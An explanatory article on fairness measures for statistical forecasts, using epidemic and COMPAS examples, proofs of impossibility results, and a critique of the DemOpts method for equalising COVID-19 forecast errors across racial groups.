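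*Toward Equitable Low-Carbon Mobility* (Zhao and Luo, 2026) applies a similar penalty to forecasts of demand at new bike stations. In Manhattan, the richest fifth of neighbourhoods has 22.8 stations per 10,000 residents and the poorest fifth has 6.3, so low ridership in poor areas may partly reflect a lack of stations.

Zhao and Luo also add a fixed bonus to the scores of lower-income sites when choosing where to build. In a simulation for New York, ranking sites by forecast demand alone put only 20% of the first ten stations in lower-income areas, although about half of the candidate sites were there. With the bonus, the share was 60%. A bonus lets anyone see how much extra weight the planners gave to poorer areas, while a penalty inside the model mixes that choice with the estimate of demand. But a bonus doesn't correct the estimate itself, which planners may also use to decide how many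 bikes each station needs.

*Fairness-enhancing deep learning for ride-hailing demand prediction* (2023) measures fairness by the gap in mean percentage error between disadvantaged and privileged groups, because earlier models tended to underestimate demand in areas where it was low. Closing this gap helps if a model predicts fewer trips than were recorded, but not if people need more trips than the records show.

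Demographic parity therefore suits forecasts where a higher number gets people more of something good and where there is reason to believe the groups have similar needs. Forecasts of health-care costs can meet both conditions. Gursoy and Kakadiaris mention programmes that use predicted costs to choose patients for extra care, which has led to racial groups being treated differently. If one group's costs were low because its members couldn't get to a doctor, equal forecasts could reflect the groups' needs more closely.

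Weather forecasts meet neither condition. Nobody benefits just because a forecast temperature is higher, and forecasting the same temperatures for Norway and Kenya would help neither country.

Epidemic forecasts are a harder case. Officials use them to allocate beds and tests, and recorded cases miss many infections, but groups' needs can differ greatly. Suppose the true rates are 60 and 20 cases per 10,000, and testing finds half the cases in the harder-hit group and all of them in the other. The recorded rates are then 30 and 20. A forecast of 25 for both groups would satisfy demographic parity, but it would harm the harder-hit group because it is even further from that group's true rate than the recorded 30. Correcting the case counts would help that group.

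### Equalised odds

Equalised odds falls between equal error and demographic parity. Like demographic parity, it requires forecasts to have the same distribution in every group, but only among cases with the same outcome. For yes-or-no forecasts, this means every group must have the same miss rate and the same false alarm rate.

Suppose a health department decides each week whether to warn two groups of counties about an outbreak. The table shows the results over 100 weeks.

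| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks with an outbreak | 30 | 10 |
| Outbreaks missed | 10 | 0 |
| False alarms | 0 | 10 |
| Warnings issued | 20 | 20 |
| Weeks forecast correctly | 90% | 90% |
| Share of outbreaks missed | 33% | 0% |
| Share of quiet weeks with a false alarm | 0% | 11% |

The forecasts are equally accurate for both groups, and they satisfy demographic parity because each group gets 20 warnings. But Group A has all the misses and Group B has all the false alarms, so the forecasts don't satisfy equalised odds.

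Castelnovo and colleagues describe two looser versions of equal error. Equality of opportunity requires only equal rates of misses, and predictive equality requires only equal rates of false alarms. Equality of opportunity seems the better choice for outbreaks, where a missed warning usually does more harm than an unnecessary one.

Equalised odds doesn't guarantee equal error. Suppose the department misses 30% of outbreaks and gives false alarms in 10% of quiet weeks for both groups, but one group has outbreaks in half of all weeks and the other in a tenth. The forecasts are then wrong in 20% of weeks for the first group and 12% for the second, a ratio of 1.67. They also violate demographic parity, because the first group gets warnings in 40% of weeks and the second in 16%. Castelnovo and colleagues report that when a yes-or-no outcome is more common in one group than the other, only a forecast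 unrelated to the outcome can satisfy both equalised odds and demographic parity.

For numerical forecasts, equalised odds requires that among counties with the same number of recorded cases, forecasts have the same distribution in every group. A weaker version requires only that the average forecast be the same. In Chi and colleagues' upper limit on the error gap, differences in that average between groups are the part that developers can influence. In the example with 40 and 20 cases, the groups never have the same outcome, so any forecast satisfies equalised odds, even the one that swaps the groups' numbers.

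Real data may also have too few observations with exactly the same outcome for a reliable comparison. One solution Hu and colleagues list is to split outcomes at a threshold and compare the groups' forecasts separately above and below it. But a split this coarse brings back the main problem with demographic parity. If weeks above the threshold average 60 cases in one group and 45 in the other, a perfect forecast will fail the comparison.

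Even with exact outcomes, a good forecaster will often violate equalised odds. Suppose one group usually has about 40 cases a week and the other about 20, and early reports are unreliable, so the forecaster predicts the midpoint between each group's usual level and its reported number. If the early reports show 30 cases for each group and the final count is also 30 for each, the forecasts are 35 and 25. Both are sensible given the groups' histories, but they violate equalised odds because they differ for the same outcome. More reliable early reports would bring the forecasts closer together, because the forecaster could rely less on each group's past.

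## Can a forecast be calibrated for every group and still have unequal errors?

A forecast can be calibrated for every group and still have unequal errors, because calibration only requires the stated uncertainty to be right for each group, and the right amount can differ between groups. If cases vary unpredictably by twice as much in one group of counties as in another, even a perfectly calibrated forecast will have errors twice as large there. Two groups can also have equal average errors when the forecast is calibrated for only one of them.

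### Calibration and coverage

Calibration within groups requires that, in each group, events forecast with probability p happen a fraction p of the time. For example, when the forecast chance of an outbreak is 30%, outbreaks should occur about 30% of the time both in Hispanic counties and in White counties.

Some researchers define calibration more loosely. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, requires only that a given score correspond to the same outcome frequency in every group, so a forecast of 30% would pass if outbreaks followed 60% of the time in each group. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, adopt a similar definition and point out that even a score equal to one minus the true risk satisfies it. The stricter definition, which requires outbreaks to follow a 30% forecast 30% of the time, is more useful for forecasts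 because people plan around the number itself.

A quantile forecast is calibrated for every group if, in each group, the outcome falls below the level-t quantile a fraction t of the time. The 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles form a 90% interval, which should contain 90% of outcomes. The share it actually contains is its coverage. *EpiFlow* (2026), on disease forecasts from wastewater, calls a forecaster overconfident if coverage is below the stated level and underconfident if it is above.

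A forecast can have correct coverage for a group overall but not in every situation. Suppose its 90% intervals contain every outcome in quiet weeks but only half of the outcomes in surges. If a fifth of weeks are surges, overall coverage is 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%, yet the intervals are unreliable during surges, when a health department most needs them.

Calibration for each place also doesn't guarantee calibration for their total. *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts* (2026) describes a model whose one-week-ahead syphilis forecasts for prefectures were close to calibrated when pooled. But its 95% interval for the national count contained the outcome in only 83% of weeks. That interval was calculated as if prefectures varied independently, which understates the chance that many will have high counts at once. An auditor who adds up a group's counties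 would need to check the interval for the sum separately.

### Why calibrated forecasts can have unequal errors

Suppose an event has a probability p, and the forecaster states that probability. If the outcome counts as 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then

expected squared error = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

If outbreaks occur in half of all weeks in one group and a tenth in another, constant forecasts of 0.5 and 0.1 are calibrated. Their expected squared errors are 0.25 and 0.09, so the group error ratio is 2.8.

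Forecasts usually change from week to week. If b is the share of weeks with an outbreak, the expected squared error of a calibrated forecast is

b(1 − b) − variance of the forecast probabilities.

The error therefore depends on how common outbreaks are and how well the forecaster can tell risky weeks from safe ones, so calibrated forecasts can have equal or unequal errors across groups. Suppose better data let the forecaster give the first group a probability of 0.1 in half the weeks and 0.9 in the other half. The variance of these forecasts is 0.16, so the error falls to 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09 and the ratio is one.

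The same is true of numerical forecasts. If outcomes follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the forecaster states that distribution correctly, then

expected absolute error of the median = σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.8σ.

The expected pinball loss at any level is also proportional to σ, so the group error ratio equals the ratio of the two spreads. With spreads of 20 and 10 cases, the absolute errors average 16 and 8. The 90% intervals are about 66 and 33 cases wide, and each contains the outcome 90% of the time. If the forecaster has used all the available information, these errors are unavoidable.

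*A Probabilistic Framework for Imputing Genetic Distances in Spatiotemporal Pathogen Models* (2025) contains an extreme example, although its groups are not groups of people. Its model estimates how much virus samples differ genetically. The model's 90% intervals contained 94.9% of the values in the low-divergence group and 90.1% in the high-divergence group. But the high-divergence group's intervals were about 27 times as wide, and its average absolute error was about 18 times as large.

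### Equal errors with unequal coverage

For a 90% interval, the pinball losses at levels 0.05 and 0.95 add up to

0.05 × width of the interval + distance of the outcome outside the interval.

A wide interval that rarely misses can therefore have the same average loss as a narrow one that misses often. The table compares two groups over ten weeks.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Interval every week | 50 to 150 cases | 70 to 130 cases |
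| Weeks inside the interval | 9 | 7 |
| Other weeks | 1 week with 160 cases | 3 weeks with 140 cases |
| Coverage | 90% | 70% |
| Loss from width | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Loss from misses | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Average pinball loss | 3 | 3 |

The group error ratio is one, but outcomes exceed the supposed upper limit three times as often for Group B's health department as for Group A's. Group B's forecast was also easier to improve. Raising its upper limit to 140 would have cut the average loss from 3 to 1.75, whereas raising Group A's to 160 would have cut it only to 2.75.

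Splitting the loss into parts shows the difference. *EpiFlow* describes the weighted interval score, the usual measure for epidemic forecasts, as the sum of dispersion, underprediction and overprediction. With the standard weights, the score is proportional to the average pinball loss over the same quantiles, so an auditor needs no extra data to publish these parts for each group. Abrar and colleagues judged fairness by average pinball loss, but their seven quantiles also form 50%, 80% and 95% intervals, whose coverage an auditor could compare across counties.

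However, comparing coverage takes many forecasts. For example, *Sequential Bayesian analysis of time-varying transmission in stratified epidemic renewal models* (2026) forecasts Irish COVID-19 cases in four age groups for the 14 days after 17 July 2022. Even if the 95% intervals were perfectly calibrated in every group and the days were independent, there would be about a 12% chance that at least one group's intervals contained 11 or fewer of the 14 outcomes, or at most 79%. Forecasts that all start from the same day tend to be wrong together, which makes such low coverage even more likely.

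### Two impossibility results

The dispute over COMPAS prompted two well-known proofs that calibration can conflict with equal error rates. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three requirements for probability forecasts of a yes-or-no event:

- the forecasts are calibrated within each group,
- among cases where the event happens, the average forecast is the same in both groups,
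- among cases where it doesn't happen, the average forecast is also the same in both groups.

They proved that all three can hold only if the forecasts are perfect or the event is equally common in both groups.

The proof needs only two equations. Let x be the average forecast in weeks without an outbreak and y the average in weeks with one. If the second and third requirements hold, x and y are the same for both groups. Calibration makes each group's average forecast equal to its share of weeks with outbreaks. If the shares are 0.5 and 0.1, then

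- 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5,
- 0.9x + 0.1y = 0.1.

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is a perfect forecast. If outbreaks were equally common in both groups, the two equations would be identical and would have many solutions, including one that gives the same forecast every week.

The result holds however the forecaster arrives at the probabilities, even if the forecaster knows every case's true risk. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if a forecast nearly meets all three requirements, either the forecast is nearly perfect or the event is nearly as common in one group as in the other.

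Chouldechova studied yes-or-no warnings instead of probabilities. Let b be the share of cases in which the event happens, and v the share of warnings that prove correct. Then

false alarm rate = b ÷ (1 − b) × (1 − v) ÷ v × (1 − miss rate).

If the same share of warnings is correct in both groups but the event is more common in one group, the groups can't have both the same miss rate and the same false alarm rate, unless every warning is correct or the forecaster never catches an event. In the Florida data on COMPAS, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. If the share of correct warnings and the miss rate had been the same for both groups, the false alarm rate for Black defendants would have been (0.51 ÷ 0.49) ÷ (0.39 ÷ 0.61) = 1.6 times the rate for White defendants.

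A calibrated forecast can have a group error ratio of one. The two proofs do not show otherwise, because neither is about average error. The calibrated forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 for one group and a constant 0.1 for the other have the same expected squared error, 0.09, although outbreaks are five times as common in the first group. These forecasts do fail the second requirement, because the average forecast before an outbreak is 0.82 in the first group and 0.1 in the second.

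### What carries over to numerical forecasts

A forecast of case numbers also implies a probability for each yes-or-no event, such as "more than 500 cases next week". The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues applies to each event separately. If high case counts are more common in one group and the forecast is imperfect, the implied probabilities can't meet all three requirements.

The theorem does not extend to the numerical forecast as a whole. Suppose each county is in either a calm or a severe phase, and the forecaster always knows which. Calm weeks are equally likely to have 10 or 30 cases, and severe weeks are equally likely to have 50 or 70. The forecaster states these probabilities, so the forecast has a mean of 20 cases in calm weeks and 60 in severe weeks. One group of counties is calm in 80% of weeks and the other in 20%.

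The forecasts are calibrated in both groups, and the average forecast is off by 10 cases every week in both. Each outcome also has the same forecast in both groups, so the forecasts satisfy equalised odds, even though the groups' average outcomes are 28 and 52. If only two outcomes were possible, imperfect forecasts could not be calibrated and satisfy equalised odds when the groups' average outcomes differed.

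The conflict returns if the only question is whether a county has more than 20 cases. The forecasts imply a probability of 0.5 that it does in calm weeks and 1 in severe ones. Among weeks that exceed 20 cases, this probability averages 0.67 in the mostly calm group and 0.94 in the other. Numerical forecasts that satisfy equalised odds can therefore violate it once officials turn them into warnings.

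Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) overlook this difference between yes-or-no and numerical outcomes in a claim about intervals in *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression*. They argue that equal coverage by group isn't enough. In census data on incomes, they found that intervals with equal overall coverage for men and women contained the outcome less often for low-income women than for men with similar incomes. They propose equal coverage among people with the same outcome, and state a theorem that the two kinds of equal coverage can't both hold whenever outcomes differ between the groups and coverage depends on the outcome.

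The theorem holds for two possible outcomes but fails for three. In the next table, coverage depends only on the outcome.

| Outcome | Coverage in both groups | Share of Group A | Share of Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 40% | 10% |
| Medium | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| High | 80% | 10% | 40% |

Both groups have an overall coverage of 90%, so both criteria hold although the groups have different outcomes.

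Coverage by outcome is also a questionable goal for forecasts. A correct 90% interval should miss the most extreme outcomes, and *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) warns that a group of extreme outcomes can have zero coverage even when every interval is right. Grouping weeks by what the forecaster knew beforehand, such as whether cases were already rising, avoids this problem.

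### Keeping calibration while equalising one error

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, found that forecasts can be calibrated for groups with different rates of the event and still be equal on one measure of error, such as the false alarm rate or a weighted sum of false alarms and misses. Equalising a second, distinct measure as well would require perfect forecasts.

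If the forecaster can't improve the forecasts for the worse-served group, the only option is to make the other group's forecasts worse. Pleiss and colleagues do this by replacing a random share of that group's forecasts with its average probability. The forecasts stay calibrated, because the event happens at the average rate in a random sample of cases. The share to replace is

(worse group's error − better group's error) ÷ (better group's error with no information − better group's error).

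For calibrated forecasts, expected squared error is one of the measures of error this method can equalise. Suppose the worse-served group gets forecasts of 0.3 and 0.7, which have an error of 0.21. The better-served group has outbreaks in 40% of weeks and gets forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9, which have an error of 0.09. If its forecast were 0.4 every week, the error would be 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. To equalise the two groups' errors, the forecaster must replace the better-served group's real forecast with 0.4 in (0.21 − 0.09) ÷ (0.24 − 0.09) = 80% of weeks. The error ratio becomes one, but the better-served group loses most of its useful forecasts and the other group gains nothing, which is known as levelling down.

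Sometimes even this doesn't work. If the worse-served group has an error of 0.25 and the other group has outbreaks in only 10% of weeks, no calibrated forecast can raise the second group's error above 0.09. Pleiss and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to equalise COMPAS's false alarm rates for Black and White defendants. In a test on heart disease, the two age groups' errors were already close, so equalising them did little harm. In a test on incomes, equalising misses between men and women widened the gap in false alarms.

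Pleiss and colleagues don't recommend their method for most uses. They object that it makes one group's forecasts strictly worse and that chance decides which members lose out. For COMPAS, they conclude that better data or more useful inputs for Black defendants would help more.

### How to equalise coverage

Equal coverage is easier to achieve than equal error, because a forecaster can always widen an interval. *With Malice Towards None* (Romano, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives a method that works with any forecasting model. The forecaster trains the model on part of the data and sets the rest aside. For each group, the forecaster measures how far the set-aside outcomes fall outside the model's intervals, counting distances inside as negative, then widens or narrows all of the group's intervals by the same margin, chosen so that they would have captured slightly more than 90% of those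 outcomes.

With 99 set-aside outcomes, the margin is the 90th smallest distance, and the expected coverage for a new case is between 90% and 91%. A group needs at least nine set-aside outcomes for the method to give a finite 90% interval.

Romano and colleagues tested this on a US survey of how much people use medical services. With one margin for everyone, the intervals were equally wide but contained 92.0% of outcomes for non-White people and 87.1% for White people. With a separate margin for each group, the intervals contained 90% of outcomes for both, and their average width was 2.74 for non-White people and 3.15 for White people on the study's logarithmic scale.

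The guarantee requires future cases to resemble the set-aside ones, and a new variant can make them differ. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) studies forecasts made one after another and defines a group's coverage over the whole sequence. This approach seems better suited to epidemics.

Other recent work defines the groups or the target more flexibly. *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (2026) allows groups to overlap, so a mixed county could count in more than one. *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (2026) searches the data for groups with low coverage instead of relying on a list. *FedCF* (2025) allows a coverage gap between groups up to a chosen tolerance. But searching for badly covered groups can mislead. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for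 Conformal Prediction* reports that a common measure of coverage in the worst-covered part of the data comes out too low even when coverage is perfect everywhere.

### The case for putting calibration first

People can plan around uncertainty if the forecast describes it correctly. Suppose hospitals in two groups of counties prepare for the upper limit of a 90% interval, and weekly cases are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 in one group and 10 in the other. With calibrated intervals, hospitals in both groups are underprepared in 5% of weeks. If the forecaster gave both groups the same interval, based on a standard deviation of 15, hospitals in the harder-to-forecast group would be underprepared in 11% of weeks and the others in 0.7%.

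Kleinberg and colleagues add that without calibration, officials have a reason to treat the same forecast differently depending on the group. If events forecast at 30% happen 50% of the time in Hispanic counties, a sensible official who knows this will adjust for it, and one who doesn't will respond too late.

Romano and colleagues defend wider intervals for one group on similar grounds. Officials can see from the extra width that the model's predictions are less certain for that group, which may prompt them to collect more data about it.

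Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that equal error rates are a poor goal in themselves. They favour estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying the same threshold to everyone. Error rates will then usually differ between groups, because they depend on how many people in each group are far above or below the threshold, as well as on how fairly the decision-maker treats people near it.

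Their example again uses COMPAS data. Suppose a court should detain anyone with at least a 25% risk of violent reoffending. According to the paper's text, making false alarm rates equal with the least loss would require thresholds of 17% for Black defendants and 31% for White defendants. But the paper then says White defendants face an overly strict threshold and Black communities suffer from an overly lenient one, which would require the two numbers to be swapped. Swapping them also makes more sense because Black defendants had the higher false alarm rate, and a higher threshold would reduce it. Either way, the court would detain some people below the 25% limit and release others above it.

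False alarm rates can also fall when forecasts get worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel made risk scores for Black defendants less accurate by averaging the scores of high-risk and low-risk people. Black defendants' false alarm rate fell to the White defendants' level only when the scores were barely better than chance, with the AUC down from 0.76 to 0.57.

These objections apply only partly to group error ratios. Average errors also depend on the distribution of outcomes, as the formula p(1 − p) shows, so a ratio far from one isn't proof of bad forecasting. But a forecaster can't improve a badly served group's ratio by blurring a calibrated forecast, because blurring can't reduce the forecast's expected squared error. Comparing errors also doesn't require officials to use different thresholds.

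### Calibrated but vague

A calibrated forecast can still be nearly useless to a group, as Corbett-Davies and Goel point out. A bank could estimate default risk from zip codes alone, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and White applicants in the same zip code default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can use them to reject creditworthy Black applicants who live in high-risk areas.

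Outbreak forecasts can also be calibrated for every group and still have unequal errors. Suppose two groups both have outbreaks in 10% of weeks. The forecast for the first group is 10% every week. The forecast for the second is 2% in nine weeks out of ten and 82% in the other. Both forecasts are calibrated. If officials issue a warning whenever the forecast exceeds 25%, they warn the second group before 82% of its outbreaks and never warn the first.

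The expected squared errors are 0.09 and 0.032, so the ratio shows a disparity that calibration misses. But constant forecasts of 0.5 and 0.1 in groups with different outbreak rates give the same ratio, 2.8. An auditor needs to know how common outbreaks are in each group to tell whether the larger error comes from a vaguer forecast or a higher outbreak rate. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (2019) is part of a line of work that treats the amount of information in a forecast as a fairness question in its own right, and it supports gathering better information over adjusting the results.

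Experiments also cast doubt on whether equal coverage is enough. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave people three difficult classification tasks, with or without a model's list of likely answers. Accuracy gains were more unequal across groups when the lists had equal coverage for each group than when they had the right coverage only for all groups combined. Cresswell and colleagues explain that equal coverage requires longer lists for groups that are harder for the model to classify, and longer lists help people less. They recommend lists of equal length instead. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) repeats their criticism of equal coverage.

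This is good evidence about choosing one answer from a list, but the recommendation doesn't transfer easily to epidemic forecasts. A hospital can prepare for the upper end of an interval without having to pick one number from it. Intervals of equal width would leave hospitals in the harder-to-forecast group short of beds more often, as in the example with a shared standard deviation of 15.

The case for putting calibration first is therefore stronger, but calibration is only a minimum standard. Once the intervals have the right coverage in every group, their widths show how informative the forecasts are for each group. If one group's intervals are much wider, the forecaster should have to show that better data or a better model could not narrow them.

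Like equal error, though, calibration is judged against recorded outcomes, so even perfect coverage can't reveal infections that testing missed.

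## What do groups gain or lose when errors are made equal?

A group gains from equal errors only if its own forecasts improve. In the main attempt to equalise errors in COVID-19 forecasts, Awasthi and colleagues trained a model to have similar errors across racial and ethnic groups. Its average error rose in Asian, Black, Hispanic and White counties, so no group gained. Two of the three ratios still moved closer to one, because errors rose proportionally most in the groups that had started with the best forecasts.

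### How DemOpts changes the training

A neural network learns by adjusting itself to reduce a number called the loss, which is normally the average forecast error. DemOpts (short for Demographic Optimization) raises the loss when errors are associated with race or ethnicity. It repeats three steps for each batch of training data:

1. Calculate the pinball loss L of each forecast, averaged over seven quantiles.
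2. Fit a regression that predicts the loss from each group's share of the county's population and from how many days ahead the forecast looks. This gives a coefficient β for each group's share.
3. For every group whose coefficient is statistically significant, add a penalty:

adjusted loss = L + sum of (|β| × the group's share × L).

Suppose the coefficient for Hispanic share is 0.5, and a county that is 60% Hispanic has a loss of 3. Its adjusted loss is 3 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 3 = 3.9. The network can reduce the extra 0.9 by forecasting this county better or by weakening the link between errors and Hispanic share across all counties.

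The regression uses each county's full population mix, so training doesn't require assigning each county to a single group. Awasthi and colleagues went back to labelling counties by their largest group only when they tested the results.

The absolute value in the formula is a problem because it adds a penalty even when a group is already well served. A negative coefficient means that errors are smaller where the group's share is larger. If the coefficient for Black share is −0.5, a county that is 60% Black with a loss of 0.6 still gets a penalty, which raises its adjusted loss to 0.78. The network could remove the association by lowering errors in other counties or by raising them in counties with larger Black shares. Lowering errors would be better for everyone, but the network was already being trained to do that before the penalty, so raising them may be easier.

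The penalty could even have the opposite of its intended effect. If training treats β as a fixed number, the penalty only gives extra weight to counties where the group's share is large, so training would focus more on improving forecasts that were already the best. The pseudocode in Awasthi and colleagues' 2024 preprint recalculates β for every batch but doesn't specify whether training accounts for the forecasts' effect on β.

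### The experiment

Awasthi and colleagues added the penalty to a Temporal Fusion Transformer, a neural network for time series that can combine changing inputs with fixed facts about a place. Its inputs were recent cases, phone-based data on travel into the county, and the county's racial and ethnic mix. The data ran from 18 March to 30 November 2020, with 207 days for training and 49 for testing, and the network forecast daily cases up to 50 days ahead. They ended the data there, before vaccines arrived, because travel and cases were less clearly related afterwards.

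The study compared DemOpts with the same network without correction and with three other corrections. Two of these, called "individual" and "group", add penalties based on how much the model overestimates cases in different groups. The third, "sufficiency", trains a separate network for each group alongside a shared one.

The next table shows the effect of DemOpts. Errors are average pinball losses per 1,000 residents, and the arrows run from the uncorrected model to DemOpts.

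| Counties | Average error | Increase | Ratio to White counties | Gap with White counties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.482 → 1.741 | 261% | 0.19 → 0.55 | 2.06 → 1.45 |
| Black | 0.600 → 1.015 | 69% | 0.24 → 0.32 | 1.95 → 2.18 |
| Hispanic | 2.784 → 3.597 | 29% | 1.09 → 1.13 | 0.24 → 0.41 |
| White | 2.546 → 3.192 | 25% | 1 | 0 |

The correction increased the error for Hispanic counties and moved both their ratio and their gap away from equality. They were the only minority counties with larger errors than White ones beforehand, so a method meant to protect minorities should have helped them first. For Black counties, the ratio improved but the gap widened. Only the Asian counties, a group of just six, moved closer to the White ones by both measures.

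The article claims more than its table supports. It says that DemOpts achieved both hard and soft error parity for all three minority groups, but the difference between Black and White counties remained statistically significant in the article's own test. It also says that DemOpts cut the distance from parity by 69.4% for Asian counties and 23% for Black counties, but the distances it reports give reductions of 44% and 11%.

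The larger percentages and the significance tests match the 2024 preprint, where DemOpts had different results. The journal article finds no significant difference between Asian and White counties, but its test uses the preprint's gap of 0.97, while its own averages differ by 1.45. The claim of hard error parity for Asian counties is therefore not supported by a test that matches the published errors.

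The preprint and journal versions report the same errors for the uncorrected model and the three rivals, but they use different rules for DemOpts. The preprint's DemOpts added a penalty whenever a coefficient was significant at the 5% level, while the journal's required significance at 0.5%. Under the preprint's looser rule, the ratios were closer to one, at 0.75 for Asian counties, 0.41 for Black ones and 0.95 for Hispanic ones. Errors were also higher in every group, reaching 2.94 in Asian counties and 3.91 in White ones. If the rule explains the difference, a stronger correction made errors more equal but forecasts worse for every group.

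### Was the loss of accuracy necessary?

Awasthi and colleagues attribute the larger errors to a trade-off between fairness and accuracy, which earlier research had also reported. They suggest that the data for Asian and Black counties may be more biased, which would make fair forecasts harder there. In the preprint, they describe the increases in error as 1 to 2.5 cases per 1,000 people and consider them acceptable for the sake of parity, though the error in Asian counties increased sixfold.

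Some trade-off between equal errors and accuracy is plausible. Many White counties are small and rural, so part of their larger error is probably unavoidable. Without new information, a forecaster can usually equalise such errors only by making some forecasts worse, and DemOpts gave the network no new information.

But a trade-off can't explain the whole loss, because the same ratios were possible with smaller errors. A forecaster could have kept the uncorrected forecasts for White and Hispanic counties and added random noise to those for Asian and Black counties until their average errors were 1.39 and 0.81. The ratios would again be 0.55 and 0.32. The Hispanic ratio would stay at 1.09, which is closer to one than DemOpts's 1.13, and all four groups would have smaller errors than with DemOpts. Nobody should add noise, because it helps no one, but any method that gives up accuracy for equality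 ought to do better than this.

The rival methods also had drawbacks. The individual method brought the Hispanic ratio almost exactly to one, but only by raising the error by 6% in Hispanic counties and 16% in White ones.

### The levelling-down objection

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that common methods for making algorithms fair often level down, which means they make one group worse off without helping another. They also argue that researchers rarely notice or justify this.

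The main example is a system that predicts who will develop lung cancer and misses more future cancers among Black patients than among white patients. Suppose it catches 60% of cancers in Black patients and 80% in white patients. The developer first moves some borderline Black patients from "low risk" to "high risk". The system now catches 70% of their cancers, but some healthy people get unnecessary scans. Moving more patients would cause too many false alarms, so a gap of ten percentage points remains.

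The developer could close the gap by moving borderline white patients from "high risk" to "low risk" until the system catches only 70% of their cancers too. Doctors would then miss more cancers in white patients, and no Black patient would be better off.

Fairness software tends to take this second step because developers set it to equalize rates with the smallest possible loss of overall accuracy. The changes that lose the least accuracy are usually to borderline cases in both groups. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, both narrowed the gap partly by lowering the better-off group's results. They also cite a study of image recognition by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods made detection worse on average in every group.

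DemOpts had the same kind of result. To their credit, Awasthi and colleagues published a table of group averages, where the loss is visible. The distances from parity alone would have shown a clear improvement for Asian and Black counties and little change for Hispanic ones. Mittelstadt and colleagues complain that papers on fair algorithms usually report only the gap between groups, which makes it impossible to tell which groups ended up worse off.

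### Can equality justify worse forecasts?

Philosophers have argued about levelling down for decades. Parfit (1997) distinguishes pure egalitarians, who care only about equality, from pluralist egalitarians, who also value people being better off. A pure egalitarian has to prefer a world where everyone is equally badly off to one where some people do better than others, while a pluralist can say that the equal world is better in one respect but worse overall.

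Hausman (2014) gives the pluralist's reply that the principle of equality implies levelling down is always good in one respect, but not that it is ever good overall. Hausman also describes a narrower principle that compares only ways of making people better off, so levelling down is never among the options. Applied to forecasts, this principle would direct new data and effort to the worse-served group and would never require increasing any group's error.

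Critics reject even the pluralist's claim that equalizing errors by making forecasts worse is better in "one regard". On the person-affecting view, an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, so if every county's forecast gets worse and no county benefits, nothing about the change is good.

Egalitarians have little to defend in DemOpts anyway, because it isn't clear that it reduced inequality. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, the philosopher Larry Temkin compares a society where people are at levels 2,000 and 1,000 with one where they are at 20 and 10. The ratio is the same, but Temkin considers the first more unequal because the gap is 1,000 instead of 10. Measured by gaps, DemOpts made errors less equal for Black and Hispanic counties, so even a pure egalitarian could welcome the change only for the six Asian counties.

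A better defence appeals to the effects of equality. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can be justified when it removes an entrenched advantage in competing for something scarce, such as the much larger budgets that men's college sports have traditionally received. They also accept it as a temporary protest. Benton County, Oregon, was trying to extend marriage to same-sex couples when it stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state settled whether those couples could marry. Jackson, Mississippi, had no such aim when it closed all its public swimming pools after a court ordered it to desegregate them.

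A developer could similarly withhold a forecast until it works acceptably for every group. That might pressure a company selling a product, but in a pandemic it would harm counties that need a forecast now.

One county can have a good forecast without making another's worse, but officials may use forecasts to divide a scarce resource. For example, a state might divide 60 ventilators between two counties in proportion to their forecasts when each county needs 30.

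| Forecasts | Errors | Ventilators | Shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 15 | 0 and 15 | 40 and 20 | 10 in the second county |
| 15 and 15 | 15 and 15 | 30 and 30 | None |
| 45 and 15 | 15 and 15 | 45 and 15 | 15 in the second county |

In the second row, making the first county's forecast worse helps the second county, so this isn't levelling down. But it helps only because both errors are in the same direction. In the third row, the errors are also equal, but the second county is worse off than at the start. Correcting the second county's forecast from 15 to 30 would solve the problem without misleading anyone.

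### Capping errors or reducing the largest one

Two other goals focus on how large each group's error is instead of how it compares with the others. The first is a fixed maximum error for every group, which Agarwal and colleagues call bounded group loss:

- minimise the average error over everyone,
- subject to each group's average error being no more than the cap.

Training can enforce this by giving a group more weight while its error is above the cap and less once it falls below. The second goal, known as minimax fairness, needs no cap:

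- minimise the largest of the groups' average errors.

Mittelstadt and colleagues relate both the cap and minimax to views in political philosophy. A cap resembles sufficientarianism, the view that everyone should have enough and that inequality above that level can be tolerated. Minimax resembles John Rawls's view that inequalities are acceptable if they benefit the worst off.

The table applies these goals to the five COVID-19 models, with a cap of 3 chosen for illustration. The second column shows the average distance |1 − ratio| over the three minority groups.

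| Model | Average distance from parity | Largest group error | Groups above a cap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.56 | 2.784 (Hispanic) | None |
| Individual | 0.55 | 2.961 (White) | None |
| Group | 0.55 | 3.131 (Hispanic) | Hispanic |
| Sufficiency | 0.56 | 2.776 (Hispanic) | None |
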